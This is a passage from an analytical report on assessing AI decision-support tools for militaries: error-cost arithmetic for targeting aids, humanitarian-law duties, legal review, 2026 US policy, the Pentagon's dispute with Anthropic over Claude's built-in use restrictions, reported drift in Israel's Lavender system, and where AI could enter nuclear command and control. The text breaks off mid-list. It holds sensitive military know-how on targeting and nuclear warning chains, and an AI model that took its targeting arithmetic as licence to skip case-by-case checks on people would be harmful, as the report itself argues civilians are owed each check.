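On 1,000 objects, the tool reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 45. But that total treats a wrong flag and a missed target as equally bad, which they seldom are. If *W* is the cost of a wrong flag and *M* the cost of a miss, the tool is better only when

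35*W* + 10*M* < 20*W* + 30*M*, or equivalently when *W* < 1.33*M*.

If a flag only sends an analyst to look at a second photograph, a wrong flag does far less harm than a missed rocket launcher, and the tool is clearly the better choice. If a flag leads straight to a strike, an officer who considers a mistaken strike three times as bad as a missed target should prefer staff working without the tool. That ratio is a judgement about lives and military need, so the trial cannot provide it. The commander who will answer for the results should set the ratio before seeing them, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that favours the tool.

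A later check can reduce the harm from wrong flags. If it stops 70 per cent of mistaken strikes and no valid ones, the harm as the same officer weighs it falls from 3*M* to 0.9*M*, and the tool is worth having again. For this officer, the tool breaks even when the check catches about 56 per cent of the mistakes. For an officer who considers a mistaken strike nine times as bad as a miss, the figure is about 85 per cent. The trial with real reviewers can test whether the check reaches these levels.

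The ratio of 1.33 is also imprecise. If the first two rows came from separate sets of 1,000 objects, the true difference in wrong flags might plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29. Even if the difference in misses were exactly 20, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 20. If the commander's ratio lies inside that range, the trial needs more cases to settle the question.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the staff use the time they save to examine more objects. The tool's error rates stay the same, but wrong flags rise from 20 to 175. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anybody needed to search the extra 4,000 objects. If so, the staff alone would have left all 400 targets among them unfound, and the tool looks better as long as a wrong flag is less than about 2.45 times as bad as a miss. If not, the headquarters has taken on 155 more wrong flags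 for targets it had no pressing reason to find.

Checking the flags also takes longer. At 15 minutes each, the 90 flags raised by the staff alone take 22.5 hours, or nearly two twelve-hour shifts. The 625 flags from the larger search take thirteen shifts. If a headquarters approves the tool based on the second row but uses it as in the third, with the same two reviewers, it is using the tool in a way it has not tested.

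The money for the tool might instead pay for more analysts or better cameras. As well as comparing the tool with existing practice, an assessor should at least ask how either of these would change the same error counts.

### Why the sum cannot override duties to civilians

This arithmetic helps in choosing between lawful ways of working, but it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, because international humanitarian law applies to each attack separately. Attackers must verify each target as far as feasible, treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They cannot count lives saved in other attacks when making that comparison.

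Suppose a tool helps a headquarters make three fewer mistaken strikes a month. The tool flags a house, and an officer who could send a drone to check it within ten minutes orders the strike without doing so. The monthly improvement does not justify that decision, because the family in the house was entitled to the check regardless of what the tool did for other families.

The ICRC applies this to AI-DSS in two recommendations. A tool's output must not be the sole basis for a legal assessment, and users must cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. In the larger search above, a headquarters without enough reviewers to cross-check all 625 flags must act on fewer of them.

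The law requires the people who use a tool to keep verifying, but it does not require armed forces to refuse every tool that makes mistakes. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes might find this perverse, since a tool that spares civilians on average seems worth using even if its users sometimes skip a check. In most cases, however, they can use the tool and still verify. The duty can even favour adoption. If software that recognises hospital emblems is cheap, reliable and already available, a commander may struggle to argue that using it was not a feasible precaution.

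### Adopting, restricting or refusing

An assessor can recommend adopting a tool as proposed if it performs better than existing practice at the commander's chosen ratio, across all the conditions in the written use case, and if its users have time to meet their legal duties. Predictive maintenance tools will often meet both requirements.

Most tools that are used close to a decision to use force should probably be adopted with limits. These might cover terrain, season, users, the number of flags per shift or the systems that receive the output. Limits that the software enforces are more dependable than limits in a manual. If the brigade's vehicle finder is approved only for daylight, it can switch itself off at dusk. If nobody may send its marks to the artillery as targets, the simplest safeguard is to have no data link between the two. The ICRC also suggests preserving "tactical patience",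 which may mean slowing down at certain points so that people have time to deliberate. One way to do this is to require a minimum interval between a recommendation and its approval.

Those who refuse a tool should state what would lead them to reconsider, such as winter imagery or a trial with trained users. Otherwise, suppliers cannot tell whether to improve the product or give up, and a refusal for lack of evidence may become a ban that nobody intended.

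Whatever the decision, someone will need to reconstruct it later, perhaps after a strike on the wrong building. The US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is a useful model for the record. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) It asks project teams to write down their concerns with an estimate of impact and likelihood, to explain how they will measure different types of error, and to consider what could happen if people used the system for something other than its original purpose. In its assessment stage, the Department of Defense asks for benchmarks of failure as well as success. To these an assessor should add:

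- the written use case and its limits;
- the error counts with and without the tool, and the number of cases behind them;
- the ratio of costs that the commander chose, with the commander's name;
- any conditions that nobody tested, and any dissent among the assessors;
- the person who can suspend the tool, and the date on which approval expires.

The expiry date means that continued use requires a new decision. Without one, the tool would stay in use until someone had the time and courage to object.

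Some events should prompt a review before that date:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its standing instructions | Retest before the new version goes into use |
| Users want to apply the tool to another task or place | Write and assess a new use case |
| Errors in a random sample exceed the stated limit | Suspend, find the cause and retest |
| Reviewers approve faster than the required check allows | Cut the number of flags or add reviewers |
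| The tool may have contributed to harm to civilians | Suspend that use and preserve the logs |

The limit on errors has to allow for chance. In the illustrative trial, 35 of the 125 flags raised with the tool were wrong, or 28 per cent. A headquarters could recheck 100 random flags each month and suspend the tool if 40 or more were wrong. If the error rate had not changed, chance would lead to a suspension in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the rate had risen to 45 per cent, each monthly check would have about a six-in-seven chance of leading to a suspension. The headquarters would still need the separate sample of unflagged objects to detect missed targets.

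The ICRC recommends a process for suspending a tool when problems with reliability, compliance or safety emerge, and for keeping it out of use until people have modified, retested and reviewed it again. Suspension works only if staff can still do the job unaided, so exercises should include days without the tool.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A decision-support tool is not a weapon, but it can be part of a method of using one. The ICRC therefore says that states must review a tool if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. A tool that nominates targets for artillery would need a review, but one that forecasts demand for spare parts would not. A tool that advises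 on whom to detain may fall outside the legal duty, but the ICRC asks states to consider reviewing all systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

These reviews must also consider the tool's users, including their automation bias. A lawyer therefore needs the results of the trial with real users as well as the classifier's accuracy on test images. The ICRC wants states to update the review whenever they use the tool in a new way or make a change that alters its function or effects.

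The systems that receive the software's output matter as much as the software itself. The ICRC would rule out any AI-DSS whose target profiles or recommendations feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. For example, a tool might send a list of suspected fighters to an officer, who examines each one. If a later update sends the list straight to armed drones that can attack on their own, the tool falls into the excluded category even though its own code has not changed. A legal review of the original arrangement is not evidence that the new one is lawful.

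Legal review has limits as a safeguard. Each state reviews its own systems and usually keeps the results secret. The United States and Israel, two of the most prominent users of these tools, have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Legal review also covers only whether a tool is lawful, while the assessor must decide whether to use it at all, and a lawful tool can still make a staff worse at its job.

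### National procedures in 2026

On paper, American guidance includes the question of whether to use AI at all. The Department of Defense divides an AI project into stages that begin with defining the use case and deciding whether to proceed, and later include assessing whether AI suits the task. Its *Responsible AI Toolkit* marks certain items as gates, which a team should settle before moving to the next stage. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) also published a version for generative AI, with a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether the technology suits their needs.

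None of this gives anyone a veto. By August 2026 the CDAO had renamed the main resource the AI Assurance Toolkit, which it describes as a means of self-evaluation. The toolkit's introduction used to offer help with "potential risks and ethical considerations" and now offers help only with potential risks, though it still refers to the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI. The department's accompanying risk guide is voluntary and states that its questions are not meant to serve as criteria for approving or rejecting a system.

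That guide does include a method for scoring risks, but somebody has to interpret the result. Assessors multiply a grade for probability by a grade for consequence. In one example, a risk with extreme consequences falls from 12 points to 4 when its probability drops from "likely" to "very unlikely". But "very unlikely" covers everything from about 0 to 20 per cent, so a disaster with a one-in-five chance scores the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. An illustrative threshold in the guide accepts individual risks below 6 points, so it would accept both. The same example also requires zero risk of harm to people, which no targeting tool could meet. The guide leaves decision-makers to replace these examples with real limits. If a system exceeds those limits, a higher level decides whether to field it.

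Political direction has since shifted towards speed. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. One flagship project is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The department also told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. It asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

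The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with retesting. A supplier that releases a model every two months would require six retests a year for each use case. Computers can rerun a large set of stored scenarios overnight, but a trial with analysts on full shifts takes longer and uses people whom the headquarters needs elsewhere. A workable compromise is to upgrade low-risk uses quickly and keep the older model for targeting until the trial is complete. The memorandum does not include that exception, but it also does not require every use to change on the same day.

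The board can waive requirements, but not those set by statute. This limit may not protect the American review of new weapons, which rests largely on departmental policy. However, the memorandum does not propose to waive legal reviews.

Britain has issued a directive rather than a voluntary guide. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so an assessor can at least take an objection to a named person. How much that person can stop will depend on their rank and on whether the schedule allows time for a refusal.

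### Restrictions set by suppliers

A company that sells a model can also refuse some military uses of it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how far such a refusal can go. Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on the government's classified networks, but it kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and the January memorandum required officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days.

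The talks failed. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, President Trump and Secretary Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

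Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one designation because the statute behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which does not describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

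On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the second statute uses the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but found its motive irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

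Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the company's restrictions differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that they concern broad areas of use and do not interfere with operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic has broadened its rules since the dispute began, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rules announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Those rules would cover many decision-support tools that the original two restrictions did not.

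OpenAI has kept working with the Pentagon while restricting some uses of its technology. On 8 July, the day the memorandum's 180 days ran out, it published principles that exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" from its contracts. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its role is to help inform such decisions. As worded, these exclusions allow a tool that recommends targets to a person. It is unclear how they fit with a contract clause that permits any lawful use. Outsiders can rarely read the contracts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

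There are reasonable arguments for and against letting suppliers refuse. Suppliers know their models' weaknesses, and Amodei argues that current systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But a private company has no public mandate to set a country's military policy, and a commander cannot depend on software that might decline a lawful task during an operation. The appeals court accepted a version of that concern.

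A supplier's restriction cannot replace an assessor's own decision. It covers broad categories of use, it can change without the customer's consent, and the government can turn to a competitor. Refusals that training has built into a model should also be tested, because they affect how the tool behaves. The forced replacement of Claude was itself a reason to test again, since trial results for one model do not carry over to another, even if the interface stays the same. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was about to finish moving all classified AI work to other models.

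### How approval drifts

Armed forces can depart from an approved use without anyone deciding to. The best-known example comes from Israel, where a system called Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and another, Lavender, concerns people. The Israeli military has acknowledged both systems, but what happened to the checks on them after October 2023 is disputed.

The main account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They told him that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said that about two weeks in, staff checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate, and received general permission to rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name,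 mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders would need the logs to settle this, as they would for the very short reviews that Kahn and colleagues doubt. The officers' accounts deserve weight because several people with direct experience gave them, but they are anonymous and describe only part of a large organisation.

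If the officers are right, the main problem was how the sample's result was used, rather than how accuracy was measured. A sample of 300 names with 90 per cent correct would put the true rate between about 86 and 93 per cent. But among 37,000 names, an error rate of 10 per cent means that the system had wrongly marked 3,700 people, and the sample's result became a reason to stop looking for them individually. One source also said that the number of names depended on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a militant. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known members less closely, so the figure of 90 per cent would no longer hold. Under the triggers set out above, that change alone should have led to a new test.

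The use of Project Maven expanded more gradually and in public, from labelling drone video to much of the targeting work of an American corps. Each extension may well have been justified, but an approval for labelling video would not have covered targeting.

The admiral commanding the 2026 operations against Iran said that his forces used several AI tools, but little else about that use is established. Claude was reportedly among the tools. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support the operations after its talks with the company collapsed. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, and the report does not specify which tasks Claude performed. Michael said in November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

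If the CNBC report is right, the department kept using a product in wartime after formally declaring it a risk to national security. The declaration may still have been sincere, since a staff in the middle of a campaign cannot easily replace a tool it depends on. The power to suspend a tool is therefore of little use unless there is a tested way to work without it.

The strike on the girls' school in Minab took place on 28 February, the first day of the campaign. The school stood next to a military compound, so an outdated map, a wrong label or a human misjudgement could each have caused the strike. Nobody has publicly shown which of them did, or that AI was involved. A record of the tools in use that day, their outputs and the checks people made would let investigators find out.

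### The argument from delay

The strongest objection to assessing a tool before adopting it is that people die in the meantime. A tool that could have detected a shepherd walking into a planned strike saves nobody until it is approved. Rivals may not pause for a similar process, and a force that loses a war because its staff was too slow has failed to protect its civilians. Supporters of rapid adoption add that tools improve through use, because real operations reveal faults that laboratory testers would not think to look for. The January memorandum takes this view and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

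Delay can lose lives, and a rough calculation shows when that is reason enough to adopt a tool without assessing it first. Suppose a new tool has a 70 per cent chance of saving four civilian lives a month and a 30 per cent chance of causing ten more civilian deaths a month until somebody notices and withdraws it. A three-month assessment would reliably show which it is. Waiting for the assessment would lose an expected 8.4 lives (0.7 × 4 × 3). Adopting the tool at once would cause an expected three deaths for every month that a bad tool stays in service (0.3 × 10). Assessing first is therefore better if a bad tool would otherwise stay in service for more than 2.8 months.

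Tools improve through use only if their users find out when they were wrong, so the argument from delay is strongest for tools whose failures are obvious and quick to correct. If a maintenance forecast is wrong, the truck breaks down and the mechanic reports it. The argument is much weaker for targeting, because a mistaken strike can look like a success from the air. Soldiers may inspect the site months later or never, and until they do, the database may record the dead as militants.

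An assessor can also get much of the benefit of early use without the risk by having the supplier install the tool in a working headquarters, where it processes live data but decision-makers don't see its output. Other staff compare that output with the headquarters' decisions and with what later turned out to be true. This exposes the tool to real weather, real decoys and an adapting enemy. This test can start on the first day and run alongside the other checks, but a trial with users is still necessary to show how they will respond to the tool's advice.

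Rivalry with other states justifies a faster process for some tools. Software that helps to intercept incoming missiles may be worth fielding after a short trial, especially if the alternative is almost no defence. But a rival's adoption of a tool is not evidence that it works. If a rival's staff proposes ten times as many targets with it, but a third are wrong, the rival wastes munitions and may make new enemies. The memorandum calls for measures of "mission impact", which could detect these problems. It also makes speed of deployment and rates of use central to how the department judges its projects, but a tool can be deployed quickly and used widely without being useful.

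A hasty decision to adopt a tool may also be hard to reverse. Annett and Giordano, in *artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, see the planned introduction of commercial language models across the Pentagon's networks as a change in who holds decision-making authority. If they are right, adoption is hard to treat as an experiment, because the staff reorganises itself around the tool and the people who knew how to work without it move on.

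None of this justifies a slow assessment. A well-run organisation can decide in an afternoon whether to use a repair-scheduling tool, and it can prepare standard test sets for common tasks before any supplier offers a product. An assessment that takes two years because three offices are waiting for one another also leads to deaths, and the January memorandum is right to treat that delay as a failure. The remedy is to assign enough people to the work and set them a deadline. If they miss it, the existing practice continues unless a commander signs a temporary, narrow exception.

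## Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

The ICRC would bar AI-DSS from all of nuclear command and control, which is a large domain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan is a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years.

American doctrine separates two terms that people often use interchangeably. Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the means of exercising it. The system as a whole must meet two demands: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. Hays (2026) calls this the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The demands can conflict because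 an extra lock on a weapon makes unauthorised use harder but gives an authorised order one more chance to fail.

### From warning to launch

The American warning sequence is the best documented because the United States publishes more about its system than any other nuclear-armed state. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines would probably give the first sign of a missile attack. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then pick up missiles coming over the Arctic. The system requires warnings from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one kind is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

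Officers hold a series of secure conference calls, each with its own script, to assess whether the launch is real, how large it is and where the missiles are heading. The first calls are for reviewing the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference is held to coordinate the response. The calls connect the president and senior defence officials with the Pentagon's command centre and with Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces.

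A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, called the "football", that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. The president can choose a plan that staff prepared in advance or an option they have adapted to the crisis. Advisers can object to the choice but not veto it. To give an order, the president proves their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit".

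The command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellites, radio and aircraft whose very low frequency signals can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that need the right code. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

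According to Hays, an intercontinental attack could come with as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and an attack with regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles with only minutes. Official sources don't publish how long each step of the response takes, but suppose, for illustration, that detection and assessment take five minutes, gathering and briefing the leaders takes five, and sending and carrying out the order takes five. With 30 minutes' warning, the president would have 15 minutes to decide, and with 15 minutes' warning, none. Software that cut two minutes from the assessment would make little difference in the first case but a very large one in the second, where the president would otherwise have no time to decide.

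This pressure applies only if the president wants to launch before the attacking missiles arrive. The president could also wait until the first explosions or until the attack is over, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear which it would do. In a slower crisis, leaders may have days or weeks to decide.

### Written rules and learned models

Computers have been part of this sequence since the 1950s. The American air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data, track bombers and guide interceptors. Later early-warning radars automatically filtered clutter from their returns, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognised infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. According to Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, rule-based software also helped Cold War nuclear forces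 with targeting, missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders.

In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions for each output. One rule might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, lasts ten seconds and climbs. An engineer can read the rule, work out which events would trigger it and check that the same input always gives the same output. The rule can still be wrong, and it works poorly in situations the engineers did not foresee.

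A learned model derives its own criteria from examples, so it can pick out patterns too complicated for anyone to write down. This makes it attractive when there are many sensors and the signals are faint. But nobody can read through its criteria as they could a set of written rules, and the model may fail without warning on inputs unlike its training examples. Saltini lists opacity and unreliability among the main limits of current deep-learning systems, along with vulnerability to cyberattack and goals that do not match their users' values.

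"AI in NC3" can therefore mean a filter from 1975 or a language model from 2026. This ambiguity explains some apparent disagreements about whether NC3 already includes AI. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that AI had been part of nuclear operations for decades. They count rule-based warning software and other narrow tools as AI, while Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer systems.

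### AI in the five functions

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction.

Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Computers already keep many of the records. Some 60 disconnected systems hold maintenance data for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface for them, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. A machine-learning model could also predict which parts will fail, but if it missed a fault, planners might count on a missile that would not work when needed. In training, Saltini sees a possible use even for a model's tendency to make things up, since it would confront staff with situations that nobody had planned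 for.

Planning means preparing and revising the options for using nuclear weapons. Staff have long used computers to match weapons to targets. A learned model could simulate how an adversary might respond to each option, and a language model could draft new options during a crisis. The most worrying failure would be an omission that is hard to notice. For example, a model might draft four options and leave out a limited one that an experienced planner would have included. The president could then choose among the four without learning of the fifth. Jensen and colleagues found that language models' advice on escalation also changes between runs, so the omission might not appear in a test.

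Situation monitoring has the most automation. It covers watching for attack, tracking forces and possible targets, and following world events. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and expects advances in AI to change how people process, verify and present the information. Some of these changes have begun. A tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.

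Combining sensors can make a warning clearer, but it can also weaken the requirement for independent evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm once in 1,000 occasions, independently of each other. Both would then be wrong together once in a million occasions. If one model interprets both streams and makes the same mistake about both once in 10,000 occasions, joint false alarms become about a hundred times as common, even though the screen still shows two sensors in agreement.

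Monitoring can also start before a missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the American military is putting AI into systems that predict nuclear launches, as part of "left of launch" operations to stop missiles before they fly. A model could learn to recognise from satellite images that a launcher has left its shelter, which is a task with a right answer. Predicting whether its crew is about to fire is much harder because it requires judging intent, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a country that had no plans to launch.

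The same tools could raise the risk of a nuclear launch even when they work. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find a country's mobile launchers and submerged submarines, that country might stop trusting its forces to survive a first strike. It would then have a stronger incentive to fire early in a crisis.

Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that lead to a choice. Secure networks connect the participants, but people still do the assessing and advising. A language model could summarise incoming reports, answer the president's questions or describe how a crisis might escalate. A misleading summary would be especially dangerous here because all the participants might rely on it and have only minutes to check it against other sources.

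Shanahan thinks language models used outside NC3 are the more immediate risk. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks one to summarize twenty reports about a rival's missile brigades, and it drops the word "possibly" from a sentence about their dispersal. Another office copies the sentence into a briefing, and a week later a nuclear planner treats the dispersal as established. The model has then changed what a commander believes, even though it was never part of nuclear command. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

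Force direction means carrying out the decision, including orders to stop an attack or disable weapons. Machines already encrypt messages and send them along several routes. AI could steer messages around jamming or spot a forged order, and American developers intend the next generation of protected communications satellites to accommodate it. If the AI failed, a genuine order, including one to stop an attack, could arrive late. The failure could be much worse if an intruder corrupted software that controls authentication or the weapon locks. Hays points out that engineers designed the locks partly to slow the process down, so software that optimises for speed could remove a deliberate delay.

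### What nuclear-armed states do and say

Strategic Command has become more open about wanting AI. The 2018 review of American nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to adopt machine learning in the "nuclear systems architecture". He also promised that a human would remain in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

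Cotton's testimony seems at odds with Shanahan's statement, six months later, that there was no evidence of any intention to integrate AI directly. The testimony can be read as covering only supporting tools, but it does little to rule out direct integration. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has continued in the same direction. In August 2026 he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI among the Pentagon's current tasks, as Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. His command is also setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance with companies and universities, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. At least one of these partners will probably offer AI, though this is an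 inference.

AI could also enter through the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that AI is central to interpreting the incoming data, and that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Some equipment already serves both nuclear and conventional forces. For example, the military certifies its protected communications satellites for nuclear orders but mostly uses them for conventional traffic. An AI tool that a conventional headquarters adopts could therefore affect nuclear command without anyone having approved it for that use.

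Evidence about the other states is much thinner. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) draws on commissioned studies of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking, and on confidential discussions with experts from those countries and the United States. Saltini concluded that all five states saw value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support, and that all stressed human oversight, though they may not mean the same thing by it. Her findings show what specialists expected in 2023 but provide little evidence of what engineers have installed since.

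Britain and France have joined the United States in promising human control over nuclear decisions, and China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini found no similar statement from Russia, although Russian experts agreed that human judgement should stay central. China's armed forces want AI throughout what they call "intelligentised" warfare. They are probably considering it for nuclear warning too, but their general doctrine does not show that they have installed it.

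India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea disclose very little about nuclear command, and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Public information does not show whether any of them uses learned models in nuclear command. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire, so the law is not evidence that a machine would decide.

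### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. According to the most detailed accounts, it automated a great deal but left one step to a small crew, although people often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a computer that would launch Russia's missiles by itself. Those accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him and others for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

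Soviet planners feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow before anyone there gave an order. The system they put on duty in 1985 would have worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched Perimeter on and gave advance permission for retaliation.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors reported explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost, officers in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets.
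4. These rockets carried radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

The conditions are rules that engineers could build into 1980s electronics, without any learned model. The United States also kept command rockets until 1991. Britain deals with the same problem through letters in which each prime minister tells the captains of its missile submarines what to do if all communications are lost.

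The role left to people is the least certain part of the system. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it, but outsiders have no official documents to confirm this. It is also unclear whether the bunker crew could refuse to launch once the conditions were met. An officer there would have been cut off from the General Staff and dependent on the readings that had triggered the procedure, so the human in the loop would probably have had no independent way to check whether the attack was real.

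The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the system by its nickname, "Dead Hand", in a public quarrel with President Trump in 2025. Neither statement shows how the system works now, and claims that Russia has added modern AI to it remain speculation.

### Six functions, from maintenance to launch

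People who argue about AI in nuclear command often have different parts of it in mind. The following list ranks these functions by how directly their output affects whether a leader orders a launch, starting with the least direct. Communications routing therefore comes second, even though sending the order is one of the last steps in the sequence.

1. **Maintenance.** Software predicts which parts will fail or finds the right repair record. The US Air Force is openly seeking AI for this work.
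2. **Communications routing.** Software finds a path for a message around jamming or damage. It does not choose what the message says, but it could delay or lose a warning or an order.
3. **Sensor-level detection.** Software classifies a heat source or radar echo as a missile or as something else. Rule-based systems have done this for decades, and learned models are at least at the experimental stage.
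4. **Attack assessment.** Officers combine sensor data with intelligence to judge whether an attack is under way, who launched it and how large it is. Data-fusion tools already shape what they see.
5. **Generation of strike options.** Staff prepare the plans from which a leader chooses. No public evidence shows a language model doing this for nuclear forces, although the planning tools that armed forces are buying for conventional war would make it easy to try.
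6. **Launch decision.** A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. No state is known to have handed this decision to AI, and in the best available accounts even Perimeter needed leaders to switch it on and officers to fire the command rockets.

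## Should AI be ruled out of nuclear command and control altogether?

The ICRC's exclusion covers all six of these functions. Its published reasons, a lack of clear goals and good data, support a ban only until the goals and data improve. Defenders of a permanent ban need a stronger argument, which they can build from the checks an assessor would apply to any other tool.

### The argument from missing evidence

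The argument has five steps:

1. An error could be catastrophic and irreversible. Nobody can recall an intercontinental missile, and the country under attack may fire back before anyone has explained the mistake.
2. No data exist on the kind of attack the system would have to recognise. The only nuclear weapons ever used in war were the two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Japan in 1945. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.
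3. Goals in a nuclear crisis are contested, and they change. A president may want to limit damage, end the war, protect an ally or punish the attacker, and may rank these aims differently after the first explosion. Nobody can write down in advance what a correct recommendation would be.
4. The decision may have to come within minutes, which leaves little or no time to check the software's output against anything else.
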